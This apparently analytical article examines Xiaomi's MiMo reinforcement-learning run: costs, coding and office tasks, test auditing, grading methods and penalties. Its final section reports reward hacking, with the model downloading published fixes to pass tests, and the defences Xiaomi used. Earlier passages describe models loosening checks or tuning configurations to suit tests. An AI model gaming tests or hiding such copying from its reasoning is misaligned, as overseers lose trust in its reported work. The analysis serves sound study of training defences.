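Xiaomi also had to keep such failures from affecting what the model learned. If a tool crashes through no fault of the model, a low score would discourage good behavior. The training software can recognize such cases and exclude them from the update.

### Was it the largest run of an open-weight model?

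Luo wrote that this was probably the largest single reinforcement-learning run so far among open models. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives one of the few costs available for comparison. It describes an open-weight model with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. MiniMax ran its reinforcement learning on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for three weeks, at a rental cost of about $535,000. Pro has slightly fewer active parameters, and its run cost almost five times as much.

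The difference in computing time is smaller. MiniMax used about 258,000 GPU-hours, at roughly $2 each. Pro used about 340,000 if Xiaomi's two runs shared 4,000 GPUs in proportion to their hourly cost, or about 510,000 if it had all 4,000 to itself. That is 1.3 to 2 times MiniMax's total, although Xiaomi's GPUs may have done more work per hour.

The comparison makes Luo's statement plausible for cost, but the other model is more than a year older, and spending on reinforcement learning has grown quickly since then. Ranking runs by number of steps would give a different order, since some developers run thousands of much smaller steps.

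Her statement is also about a single run, so a developer that trains separate specialists and merges them, as Xiaomi did for V2.5-Pro, could spend more in total without any one run being as large. She said only that the run was "probably" the largest, and the public figures don't support a much stronger claim. Moonshot may have matched the run within weeks, when it trained Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro.

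## The training tasks and the software agents worked in

Xiaomi mixed five kinds of task in the reinforcement-learning run. The *MiMo-V2.6* report gives their shares. If those shares apply to each batch of 1,568 prompts, one training step contained roughly these numbers:

| Field | Share | Prompts per step | Main way of checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68% | 1,066 | Running tests |
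| Visual design | 13% | 204 | Comparing designs, or measuring similarity to a reference |
| General tool use | 12% | 188 | Yes-or-no criteria |
| Security | 4% | 63 | Exact rules |
| Context following | 3% | 47 | Not described |

The coding share includes competition problems as well as work on real programs. Context following presumably means sticking to the instructions and facts in a long conversation.

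### One run instead of several specialists

Xiaomi replaced V2.5-Pro's separate specialists with one training run for all fields, called "You Only RL Once", because it expects varied practice to teach skills that also work on unfamiliar tasks. Leiphone writes that in every field, whether an agent is repairing a program or building a web page, it has to work out what information is missing, choose a tool, check the result and decide whether to keep searching or change its plan.

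Three months earlier, a group at Xiaomi that included Luo had published evidence for the opposite approach. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, in mathematics, instruction following and software repair. They measured how much of a specialist's improvement each method of combining the fields achieved:

share of the gain = (combined model − starting model) / (specialist − starting model)

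In software repair, the starting model solved 35.8% of the tasks, the specialist 51.2% and the model from a mixed run 48.8%. The mixed run therefore achieved 84% of the specialist's gain (13.0 of 15.4 percentage points). Averaged over the three fields, it achieved 88% of the specialists' gains, compared with 94% for a model distilled from the three specialists.

Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to interference. The model uses the same parameters for every field, so an update that helps with one can undo progress in another. When they trained the model on the fields one after another instead of mixing them, it got worse at mathematics while learning software repair.

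The result is weak evidence against the V2.6 approach. In software repair, distillation scored 50.4% and the mixed run 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500. The fields also had less in common than most of V2.6's, since a mathematics problem doesn't require an agent to use tools and respond to their output.

During the V2.6 run, scores on the coding, office and design benchmarks all rose, so no field clearly improved at the expense of the others. Specialist models with the same total budget might have improved more, but Xiaomi hasn't published that comparison. It still made some use of specialists, distilling several teachers into the model after the mixed run.

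### Where the coding tasks come from

Xiaomi used five methods to create coding tasks:

- **GitHub records.** Developers on GitHub describe faults in "issues" and propose changes in "pull requests". If an issue explained the change well enough, Xiaomi used it as the task description. Otherwise a model wrote a description from the finished change, with instructions to leave out anything that would reveal the solution.
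- **Requests from employees.** Xiaomi's staff contributed everyday jobs, such as adding a feature or tidying up old code, and agents wrote the tests.
- **Detailed specifications.** These tasks give the model many requirements to satisfy at once.
- **Existing source code.** An agent removes a working feature from a program, and the model has to build it again.
- **Extended tasks.** Agents made long tasks by adding requirements and making different parts of the program depend on one another.

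Xiaomi also took tasks from public collections and licensed others from data vendors. It doesn't say how many came from each source.

The method that starts from source code is the best documented. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that most earlier methods needed an issue, a recorded change, existing tests or written documentation, so they worked only on the parts of a program that had one of these. The method's agent looks for a feature with behavior visible from outside, removes the code behind it and describes what the feature should do. It then runs the original program on various inputs and turns the results into tests. The tests must fail in two fresh copies of the program without the feature and pass in four copies with it.

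This produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 programs in 23 programming languages. The median solution adds or deletes 142 lines, and about two-thirds of solutions change more than one file.

### How an auditing agent finds bad tests

A test can accept a bad solution, which is a false positive, or reject a good one, which is a false negative. To find such errors, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent then received the task description, the tests, the reference solution and the full record of all four attempts. It worked out what a correct solution required, judged each attempt against that and compared its verdicts with the test results.

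Suppose the task is to make a calendar program raise an error when a user enters an impossible date. The test enters 30 February and expects an error with the message "day out of range", although the task description says nothing about the wording. The four attempts might turn out like this:

| What the new code does | Test | Auditor | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all impossible dates, with the expected message | Pass | Correct | None |
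| Rejects all impossible dates, with the message "no such day" | Fail | Correct | False negative |
| Rejects 30 February but accepts 31 April | Pass | Wrong | False positive |
| Accepts every date | Fail | Wrong | None |

If these four attempts were a training group, their average score would be 0.5. The code that accepts 31 April would get an advantage of +0.5 and the correct code with its own message would get −0.5, so training would encourage the mistake and discourage the correct solution. Removing the check on the wording and testing more dates would fix this.

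Four attempts won't reveal every bad test. If one attempt in five exposes a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of four will is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The auditor is also a model and can misjudge an attempt, and Xiaomi doesn't report how often the auditor's verdicts matched those of human programmers.

Some tests give different results when nothing has changed, for example because they depend on timing. Xiaomi therefore required the same outcomes in eight reruns, both before and after applying the reference solution where there was one. This check catches very unreliable tests but misses many slightly unreliable ones. A test that fails at random one time in ten has a 43% chance of passing eight times in a row.

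### Do the checks make training better?

Ye and colleagues used MiMo-V2.5 to compare training on checked and unchecked tasks. The unchecked tasks had their own tests but had not gone through the cleaning, repeated runs or filtering.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | 200 CodeMidas tasks kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 checked | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1% | 43.2% |
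| 5,545 checked | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on even 1,000 checked tasks gave slightly better results on these two tests than training on 8,000 unchecked ones. On SWE-bench Pro, however, training on the full checked set gave a score only 0.6 points higher than training on the unchecked set.

The size of each set may matter less than the table suggests. Each training step used 32 tasks, so the 70 steps in the published learning curves needed only about 2,240 tasks, plus any that the software discarded. Most of the 8,000 unchecked tasks may never have been used. Increasing the number of checked tasks from 3,000 to 5,545 should also have made little difference, so part of the improvement with the larger set could be chance.

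It is also unclear which check helped most. One filter kept only tasks that a strong model solved on some attempts but not all. This removed some faulty tasks, but it also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard to be useful for training. The checked set could therefore have worked better even if all the unchecked tests had been correct.

Training on the full set also changed how the agent worked. It read or searched the code 40 times before its first edit, up from 27. On the tasks kept out of training, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task. The checks may have caused the difference, or the agent may write more of them when an attempt is already going well.

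### Offices made of files and imitation software

An agent doing office tasks needs documents to read, records to change and programs to use. Real online services are unsuitable for large-scale training because they limit requests, depend on the network and are difficult to reset for each of 16 attempts. Xiaomi therefore had agents build local imitations that reproduce the supported operations of real software, including its error messages. It used the original versions of programs that already run without an outside service.

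One agent plans each office, using web searches to make it realistic, and decides which files and database records should relate to one another. Other agents then create the contents in parallel. A reviewing agent looks for contradictions in names, sums and dates, and the system repairs them. Contradictions could leave a task with no right answer, but removing them may also make these offices tidier than real ones, where people often have to deal with contradictory records.

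Another agent explores the finished office and invents a task that suits it, starting from a list of common professional jobs. It breaks success down into small yes-or-no criteria. For a task about paying a supplier whose invoice doesn't match the order, the criteria might be:

- The database contains a payment for the correct amount.
- The note to the manager explains why the invoice and the order differ.
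- No other supplier's record has changed.

Code can check the payment and the other records, but a language model has to read the note. If the same model gives different answers when asked again, or different models disagree, the criterion is probably ambiguous.

Judges can agree on a verdict even when the criterion is flawed. In the supplier example, an empty note would pass a criterion that only requires a note to exist. Xiaomi therefore collected attempts from models of different abilities and had a reviewing agent compare the work with the verdicts. The reviewer would tighten the criterion that let the empty note pass and loosen one that required a particular title. Xiaomi also tested the criteria with fake solutions that looked right but didn't do the job.

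The process produced thousands of offices. Xiaomi doesn't report how many criteria the reviewers changed, or how often the final criteria matched the judgment of people who do such work.

### Judging designs

The visual tasks include making websites, games, slides, videos and 3D scenes. Some require an original design and others a copy of an existing one, and Xiaomi grades the two kinds of task differently.

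An original design has no correct answer to compare with, so Xiaomi first wrote criteria for the basics, which require the page to run, follow the instructions, have a sound layout and look reasonably good. Once these criteria were stable, Xiaomi also had the grading model compare all the finished pages in a group side by side and pick out the clearly stronger and weaker ones.

Comparison suits this kind of training because a rollout's advantage already depends on its performance relative to its group. Judging which of two pages looks better is also often easier than scoring each out of ten. But comparison alone would reward the best page in a group even if all 16 were bad, so the fixed criteria are still needed. The model will also tend to learn the grader's taste, which may differ from that of the pages' users.

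For copies, Xiaomi relies mainly on similarity measures, such as how closely the pixels match. Pixel matching takes little compute and is consistent, but it can be misleading. If 90% of a page is white, a blank page matches 90% of its pixels, while a good copy whose text sits slightly too low may lose points on every line. So a language model also judges the overall likeness.

### Why security tasks use exact rules

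In the security tasks, agents reproduce bugs that people have already confirmed in real software. Tens of thousands of these bugs are available, with a reliable record of the right answers. A fixed set of rules compares each agent's result with that record.

Xiaomi rejected language models as judges here because they can give different verdicts on the same result. If all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, an exact rule passes them all, and the training software discards the group. A judge that wrongly rejects one correct result in ten would fail one or two of them on average, and the update would discourage correct work. The rule also takes almost no compute to run. Office reports and web pages need a model's judgment because no simple rule can recognize a good one.

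### Small harnesses instead of finished products

The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. In Xiaomi's tests, Qwen3.5-9B solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 36.4% in another. Training in a single harness could widen such gaps, because the model might learn habits that depend on that harness's tools or instructions.

Xiaomi decided against training in several finished products, such as MiMo Code and Codex, for two reasons. First, these products contain many instructions and safeguards that the grader doesn't check. A model instructed to ask before deleting a file, but scored only on the tests, can learn to ignore the instruction. Second, the parts of these products are hard to separate, so researchers can't easily change one part, such as the tools, and leave everything else the same.

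Xiaomi built what it calls mini-harnesses. Each has the same basic loop, with a set of instructions, some tools and a way of managing the context. The team can swap any of these parts and has different versions for coding, office, visual and security work. All 16 rollouts in a group use the same configuration, so differences between their scores don't come from the harness.

### What happened in unfamiliar harnesses

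Xiaomi tested this approach on DeepSWE. It trained a model in four mini-harnesses, then tested the model in those four and in three it had not trained in: Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, a very simple coding harness. The model's score rose in all three unfamiliar harnesses, and the average across them went from about 50% to 66%. The gap between its scores in familiar and unfamiliar harnesses also narrowed.

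Most of what the model learned applied beyond the mini-harnesses. Its scores in Codex and Claude Code would not have risen so much if it had only become better at using the mini-harnesses' tools. The model may already have encountered Codex and Claude Code in mid-training, though, since Xiaomi doesn't say which harnesses produced the agent records it used there.

The experiment doesn't show that training in several harnesses caused the improvement. A model trained in only one might have improved just as much in the three unfamiliar harnesses, and Xiaomi reports no such comparison. Those three were also all for coding, so the result provides little evidence about office or design work in unfamiliar software.

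Xiaomi repeated the experiment with its small 9B model on three coding benchmarks. The scores rose in all seven harnesses on every benchmark, but by less in the unfamiliar ones. These are the average gains from reinforcement learning, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Four training harnesses | Three unfamiliar harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.2 | 2.0 |
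| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 7.4 | 3.9 |

On Xiaomi's own benchmark, only about half the gain carried over. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses grew on all three benchmarks, whereas it had shrunk in the DeepSWE experiment.

Reinforcement learning also did little to make the 9B model less sensitive to its harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 24.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning on material from MiMo, a stronger model, reduced the gap to 6.8 points, and it was still 6.8 points after the multi-harness reinforcement learning run.

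Xiaomi also trained the 9B model in a single harness, and its SWE-bench Verified score rose by 5.1 points. But Xiaomi published only one score per benchmark for this version, not its results in each of the seven harnesses. Those results would show whether training in several harnesses helps a model work in new ones.

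## How attempts were graded

Tests only pass or fail, so a clean repair and a messy one get the same reward if both pass. In the Matplotlib task, one rollout might fix the two places in the code that make hidden labels reappear, while another might add code to hide the labels again after every drawing command. If both passed, they would get the same advantage, even though the workaround clutters the library and could spoil other people's charts.

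Xiaomi therefore had models inspect the coding attempts in addition to running the tests. All grading together took about an eighth of the cost of Pro's run. According to the *MiMo-V2.6* report, Xiaomi used Groupwise Reward Synthesis (GRS) for some of the coding-agent tasks that the model usually solves, and Groupwise Advantage Redistribution (GAR) for all the others.

### Criteria written in advance

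To prepare for GRS, Xiaomi collects several rollouts of the same task before training and has an agent compare them. The agent also has access to the task description and the source code. It then writes two lists of criteria for that task. One covers the solution, such as whether it handles unusual inputs and fits the surrounding code. The other covers behavior, such as whether the model gathered evidence before editing and checked the effects of its changes.

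The agent uses the rollouts to find possible criteria, but judges whether each one is fair by what the task requires. It can include a task requirement that no rollout met, and it doesn't penalize other rollouts for lacking an incidental choice found in one successful rollout.

During training, a grader enters the environment each new rollout leaves behind, inspects the code and the record of the work, and gives a score for each list. The reward is the product of three numbers:

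R = (test result) × (solution score) × (behavior score)

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and a group has only four rollouts:

| Rollout | Test | Solution | Behavior | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean repair, well checked | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | +0.42 | +0.25 |
| Sound repair with some clutter | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| Messy repair found by guesswork | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.18 | +0.25 |
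| Careful attempt that fails | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Because the formula multiplies, a failed attempt gets no credit for good style. The messy repair passed its tests but still has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. That is reasonable on a task the model usually solves, since it has plenty of better solutions to learn from. On a hard task it could discourage one of the few successes, which may be one reason Xiaomi kept GRS to tasks with high pass rates. Another may be that when all 16 rollouts pass, the tests alone provide no training signal, while the scores can still distinguish good work from bad.

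Leiphone writes that the criteria change with the problems the current model shows, but Xiaomi describes criteria that are written once and then reused. Such criteria can miss bad behaviors that emerge later in training. Xiaomi hasn't published a comparison of training with and without GRS.

### Ranking the attempts that pass

During training, GAR compares the 16 rollouts in a group once all of them have finished. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the grader as an agent whose workspace contains the task description, the source code, the test results, and the complete record and final changes of every rollout.

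At the lengths Xiaomi reports for the main run, 16 rollouts total roughly two million tokens, twice what the model can take in at once. So the grader starts from a turn-by-turn summary and opens only the parts that need a closer look. It can also run its own checks. For every negative judgment, it has to cite a place in the code, an event in the record or the result of a check. The grader doesn't rank the failed rollouts, but it reads them because they show which requirements are easy to miss.

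Each passing rollout gets a score from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Scores well | Scores badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 30% | Repairing the cause of the fault | Covering up the symptom |
| Precision | 25% | Changing the right places and covering the whole behavior | Scattered special cases, redundant fallbacks |
| Minimality | 20% | Only the edits the task needs | Unrelated reorganization |
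| Side effects | 15% | Leaving other behavior as it was | New risks in core parts of the program |
| Consistency | 10% | Reusing the program's own code and conventions | Improvised mechanisms, a different style |

Rollouts fall into three tiers based on their scores. A rollout reaches the top tier if it scores at least 4 on every criterion and there was no severe problem in how the model worked. An unrequested rewrite or a workaround aimed at the tests, among other things, puts it in the bottom tier. Within each tier, rollouts are first ranked by weighted score, but the grader can change the order if it has evidence and can declare ties.

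A rollout's tier and rank determine its quality factor. In Flash's settings, the best rollout in the top tier gets 1 and any others in that tier get 0.9. Rollouts in the middle tier get values from 0.85 down to 0.4 in equal steps, and all rollouts in the bottom tier get 0.2.

Within the middle tier, a rollout's factor depends on its rank, not on how much better it is than the next one. If a group has two middle-tier rollouts, the better one gets a factor of 0.85 and the other gets 0.4, unless the grader judges them tied. A small difference in quality therefore more than doubles the credit.

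Xiaomi first graded attempts with Claude Opus 5, which took about 2,000 seconds per group. For both Flash and Pro, it then switched to the version of Pro from just before reinforcement learning, which takes about 600 seconds. Dong and colleagues write that this grader kept good accuracy, but they give no figure.

### Moving credit between them

GAR starts from the ordinary advantage Aᵢ, a rollout's test result minus the group average. It multiplies the advantage of each passing rollout by its quality factor fᵢ and by a common factor λ:

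A′ᵢ = λ × fᵢ × Aᵢ

λ = (sum of Aⱼ) / (sum of fⱼ × Aⱼ), with both sums over the passing rollouts

Failed rollouts keep the advantage they had. If 5 of 16 rollouts pass, the group average is 0.3125 and each pass starts with an advantage of 0.6875. Suppose the quality factors are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. They average 0.8, so λ is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and the new advantages are:

| Quality factor | Before | After |
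|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.859 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.859 |
| 0.8 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.516 |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.516 |
| **Sum** | **3.438** | **3.438** |

The two best rollouts together gain as much as the two worst lose, and the rollout with an average factor does not change. Unlike in GRS, every passing rollout keeps a positive advantage.

The common factor can become very large when most of the passing solutions are poor. Suppose one of the five is excellent and the other four are in the bottom tier. The factors then average 0.36 and λ would be 2.78, so a single rollout would pull on the model almost three times as hard as before. For Flash, Xiaomi limits λ to 1.5. The positive advantages then no longer balance the negative ones, so the software recenters the group by subtracting the new average, which is −0.099 here, from all 16:

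| Rollout | Tests alone | No cap | With the cap | After recentering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The excellent pass | 0.688 | 1.910 | 1.031 | 1.130 |
| Each of four poor passes | 0.688 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.305 |
| Each of 11 failures | −0.313 | −0.313 | −0.313 | −0.214 |

The passing rollouts keep their order but receive less total credit, and the failures count less. When the cap doesn't apply, the average is already zero, so recentering has no effect.

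If only one rollout passes, λ usually cancels its quality factor, so even a middling solution to a very hard task gets full credit. If that one pass is in the bottom tier, canceling the factor would take a λ of 5, but λ is limited to 1.5 for Flash, so the solution gets only about a third of full credit.

### What grading changed in training

Dong and colleagues tested GAR by training Flash on coding tasks alone, with 128 prompts per step instead of 1,568. One run used only the tests and another used the full method. A third applied the quality factors without restoring the lost credit or recentering. These were the results on DeepSWE at step 28:

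| Training | Tasks solved | Turns per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 50.2% | 132.3 | 191,900 |
| Quality factors without redistribution | 56.2% | 143.5 | 236,000 |
| Full GAR | 62.2% | 111.6 | 172,900 |

The run with tests only had done better a little earlier, solving 58.5% at step 20. But its attempts kept getting longer, more of them hit the length limit before finishing, and Xiaomi stopped the run at step 28. With GAR, the number of turns stayed roughly stable and training could continue to step 52, with the score peaking at 63.4% at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, the run with tests only stayed at about 59% from step 16, while the one with GAR kept improving and reached 62.5% at step 52.

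The third run shows why the balance between positive and negative advantages matters. If the software only takes credit away from passing rollouts, the penalties for failure outweigh the rewards for success, and the model mostly learns what to avoid. In this run, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, rose from 0.36 to 0.91 in 30 steps, compared with 0.51 under the full method. Recentering alone might have prevented much of this rise. Dong and colleagues warn against blaming reward adjustments in general for the instability, and they publish no run that lowers the rewards and then recenters.

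The 12-point gap at step 28 also probably overstates GAR's benefit, because the run without GAR was collapsing by then. The peak with GAR is about five points above the 58.5% that the other run scored at step 20, and it came after more than twice as many steps. Remedies that need less compute might also have kept the run without GAR going. In the main run, Xiaomi gave every prompt equal weight to slow the growth of rollouts, but in these tests prompts with long rollouts counted for more. With only one run of each kind, chance could account for part of the difference.

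The test also helps assess whether 30 enormous steps were a good use of the main run's budget. Flash reached 63.4% in the small run after about 90,000 rollouts. In the main run, it scored 60.8% after 426,000 rollouts and 65.7% after 753,000. The comparison favors the small run, because that run practiced only coding and 63.4% was its best checkpoint. Still, the difference in rollouts is large enough to suggest that much smaller batches can work well for coding.

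To see whether the code had improved, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade attempts at 30 DeepSWE tasks from both runs, shuffled and without labels. At step 28 it rated the attempts from the GAR run 4.03 out of 5 on average and the others 3.70. Among attempts that passed the tests, those from the GAR run had an average win rate of 69.8%. Opus 5 applied the same five criteria that the training had rewarded, so the results show that the model learned to meet those criteria. They don't show whether the maintainers of a program would agree with the ratings, because nobody asked any maintainers.

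Xiaomi also audited the code for habits that maintainers dislike. Under pressure to pass more tests, the model trained without GAR had increasingly begun to:

- add code for compatibility problems that might not exist;
- catch errors and carry on silently, which hides failures;
- loosen the checks on what users enter;
- expose internal parts of a program to outside code;
- change configuration settings to suit the tests.

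新智元 calls the results bloated catch-all patches. The model trained with GAR tended to write smaller changes that stayed within the task. Xiaomi doesn't say how often either model did any of this, so it's unclear how much cleaner the code became.

Both main runs used GAR, and there is no run of that size without it for comparison. Dong and colleagues report final scores on SWE-bench Pro, which is missing from Xiaomi's main results table. Pro solved 62.7% and Flash 60.9%, close to Kimi K3's 63.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.5% but far behind Claude Opus 5's 79.9%. Flash had scored slightly higher, 62.5%, in the small run that trained it only on code.

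### Penalties for length and faulty tool calls

Xiaomi also penalized successful rollouts that were much longer than the others in their group. The penalty applies only if enough of the group passed, so that the model stays free to try long solutions on hard tasks. The software takes a chosen percentile of the successful rollouts' lengths as the reference length ℓ* and deducts from the reward of a rollout of length ℓ:

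deduction = X × [ (ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ) ]^γ

The value in brackets is limited to between 0 and 1. X is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess length that goes unpunished, s is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and γ makes the deduction rise more steeply towards the end. Xiaomi doesn't publish its settings. For example, with a reference of 100,000 tokens, X = 0.3, δ = 0.2, s = 1 and γ = 1, a rollout of 120,000 tokens would lose nothing, one of 160,000 would lose 0.15, and one of 200,000 or more would lose 0.3.

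When nearly every attempt in a group passes, a long solution's reward can fall below the group average. GAR then treats that solution's advantage as zero before redistributing the credit, however good the code is.

The other penalties apply to single steps within a rollout. A successful rollout may include a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and since every token shares the rollout's advantage, training would reinforce the mistake. Xiaomi's software flags invalid tool names, badly formed arguments and broken formatting. The flagged tokens get no credit if the rollout's advantage is positive, and a multiple of the usual penalty if it is negative.

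The software then adjusts the remaining tokens across the whole batch to keep the totals the same. Suppose the rollouts with a negative advantage contain 1,000 tokens at −0.5 each, a total of −500, and 100 of them belong to faulty tool calls. If the penalty for those 100 doubles to −1 each, they account for −100. The penalty for the other 900, which had no detected errors, then shrinks to about −0.44 each, so that they account for the remaining −400. The totals don't always match exactly, because these adjustments are limited.

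This check catches only errors that a fixed rule can recognize, so it doesn't flag a pointless search if the command is correctly written. For some problems, such as text that degenerates into repetition, the software can also stop a rollout early and give it a reward of zero, which saves the compute needed to continue it.

Xiaomi reports that the length penalty slowed the growth in tokens and made the model better at tasks outside its training. It publishes no measurements of these effects or of the tool-call penalties' effects.

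### Did the solutions become shorter?

In its report's summary, Xiaomi credits the extra grading with steering the model towards "shorter, more token-efficient solutions". In the report's results, token counts generally rose along with scores during the main run on DeepSWE, AutomationBench and Xiaomi's visual design benchmark.

In the small coding runs, grading slowed the growth in Flash's token use but didn't stop it. Flash used 10% fewer tokens on DeepSWE with GAR than without it at the same step, but its training rollouts still grew by half, from 46,500 tokens at the first step to 69,900 at step 30. 新智元 writes that the grader leads the model to finish its tasks with shorter paths and fewer tokens, which is true only compared with an ungraded model, not with the same model earlier in training.

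The design of the penalties helps explain why. A rollout loses reward for being long compared with the other successful rollouts in its group, so if they all grow together, the reference length grows too and none of them loses reward. GAR's five criteria apply to the code, so they don't penalize a model for searching a long time before it makes a small, tidy change. The tests reward solving more tasks, and reading more files or rechecking the work often helps with that.

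Longer attempts aren't necessarily wasteful, since one model may need 150,000 tokens to solve a task that another gives up on after 50,000. A fairer measure of efficiency would be the number of tokens used on tasks the model could already solve at the start of the run. If those attempts became shorter, the model became more efficient, and the overall growth came from more work on harder tasks. Xiaomi publishes only the averages over all tasks.

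### A grader from the same family

The grader for Pro was a fixed copy of the model from the start of the run, so by the end it was ranking the work of a clearly stronger model. It must sometimes have judged solutions to tasks it would have failed itself. Ranking is easier than solving, especially with the test results and 16 attempts to compare, but a fixed grader has more chances to miss something as the model improves.

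Language models also tend to favor their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how other models ranked the same answers, and every judge ranked its own more favorably. Hiding who had written the answers removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges mostly respond to something in the text itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) covers models that also take images, and again every judge preferred its own output. In nine of 12 pairings within a family of Qwen-based models, the judge also favored the related model's output.

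The evidence that models favor their own family is more mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often large models picked the work of smaller models in their family with how often other judges picked it. With the same-family judge, the win rate was 3.8% higher for Gemma and 2.6% higher for LLaMA, but 2.8% lower for Qwen. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that some apparent favoritism may be correct, because a judge's own family might have written the better answer.

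Most of this bias should cancel out in Xiaomi's training. All 16 rollouts in a group come from the same model, or from versions a few updates apart, so a grader that favors MiMo's work in general would score all of them higher. A preference for particular features can still do harm. *Who Judges Matters* reviews earlier research that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. If Xiaomi's grader shares this tendency, it would favor solutions most like what it would have written, and pull the model back towards its old habits.

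The tests limit the harm a biased grader can do. No ranking can turn a failure into a success, and in the Flash settings a passing rollout's quality factor is at most five times another's. If the grader returns an unusable result, such as a ranking with a rollout missing, the software reverts to the ordinary advantages. It also resets the reward to zero for confirmed cheating. A biased grader could do more harm in office work and original design, where a model's judgment decides much of the reward.

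Dong and colleagues describe several related methods from other researchers in 2026. ReCode scores each passing solution separately, so it can't use one attempt to show that part of another was unnecessary. Groupwise Ranking Reward compares correct answers, but its grader reads them in a single pass and can't run anything. PAPO adds a quality bonus or penalty to passing attempts' advantages instead of multiplying them, so a large enough penalty can make a passing attempt's advantage negative when most of the group has passed. GAR avoids this with ordinary test rewards, and its grader can investigate the attempts. Dong and colleagues didn't test GAR against any of the three, so any benefit over them is inferred from the methods' designs.

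Xiaomi could have checked the grader with fairly little effort. It had used both Claude Opus 5 and its own model as graders, so it could have reported how often the two ranked a group of attempts the same way. It could also have had experienced programmers rank a sample of the groups on which the two models differed.

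## Reward hacking and the defences against it

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task. In Xiaomi's repair tasks, models repeatedly did this by copying existing fixes. Many of the tasks come from open-source projects whose developers fixed the fault long ago, so the fix is on the internet, and sometimes a copy is still on the machine where the agent works.

### Copying the published fix

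The *MiMo-V2.6* report quotes the model's reasoning from five such attempts. In one, the model had to fix the Matplotlib fault that makes hidden tick marks reappear. It wrote, "Let me directly fetch and inspect the relevant files from the latest matplotlib." It then downloaded the current version of the library and read the file with the fix, instead of looking for the cause in the code it had. In another attempt, the model had to repair pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. It installed a newer release and used its source code as an answer key.

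Programmers routinely do this at work, and employers often welcome it. In training it defeats the purpose, because the model is rewarded for a diagnosis it didn't make.

The tests run only the finished code, and a copied fix is the developers' own solution, so it passes. Better tests wouldn't help, because only the record of how the model reached its answer shows whether it copied the fix.

Scoring each attempt against the others in its group makes the problem worse on hard tasks. If 15 honest attempts fail and one copied fix passes, the copy gets the largest possible advantage, +0.94. Training therefore reinforces copying most strongly on the tasks that the model can't yet solve.

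Xiaomi had met this problem before. Its report on V2-Flash says that the official copies of the SWE-bench tasks still contained later changes to the programs, including the fixes. To measure the problem, Xiaomi trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on uncleaned tasks and counted suspicious commands such as `git log --all`, which lists a project's full history. It then cleaned its own tasks and reported that V2-Flash showed no reward hacking. The V2.6 report, however, says that MiMo showed a tendency towards it in early experiments. Both statements may be true, because counting Git commands would not detect a model that downloads Matplotlib.

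### Corrected examples in mid-training

Xiaomi's first defence was to turn these early cases into training examples. MiMo reviewed the faulty reasoning in each case, rewrote that turn and continued from the task description. For the Matplotlib task, MiMo might write in the new turn that downloading the latest version would bypass the repair, then return to the function in the assigned code. Xiaomi kept the original mistake recognizable in the rewritten reasoning, presumably so that the model would learn to correct itself after a bad start.

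Xiaomi writes that these examples "improved the model's alignment", but it gives no measurement and doesn't say how many there were. They might also have taught the model to leave out the telltale sentence and copy the fix anyway. That would make cheating harder to spot in the later audits, which rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Giving the same unprotected tasks to models trained with and without the examples would show whether the training reduced copying.

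### Removing the answers

Next, Xiaomi cleaned the environments, because building a project with the reference solution in place can leave traces of the solution. It deleted build logs, test outputs, leftover patches and compiled files. It also cleared caches, including some outside the project's folder, but kept the other software the project needs to run offline.

The project's history also needed cleaning. Git, the system most programmers use to record changes, stores each saved version as a "commit". Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that deleting a branch removes only a name that points to a commit. The commit stays in Git's storage until a cleanup removes it, so an agent that knows the right commands can still find it. Xiaomi says it kept everything up to the version the agent starts from and removed the later commits, along with the names pointing to them.

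Xiaomi also cut off network access and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions. All five quoted cases involved fetching something from the internet, so cutting the connection would have stopped them all. But a model can also copy from files on the machine. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that recovered working code from a build folder and from a second copy of the source, and its team made much the same deletions as Xiaomi.

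Some evidence suggests that Xiaomi's cleaning was incomplete. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, or 19%, the implementation was still on the project's main branch. These tasks probably come from the set of about 3,000 that Xiaomi released for other researchers, and Xiaomi may have packaged that set differently from the tasks in the main run.

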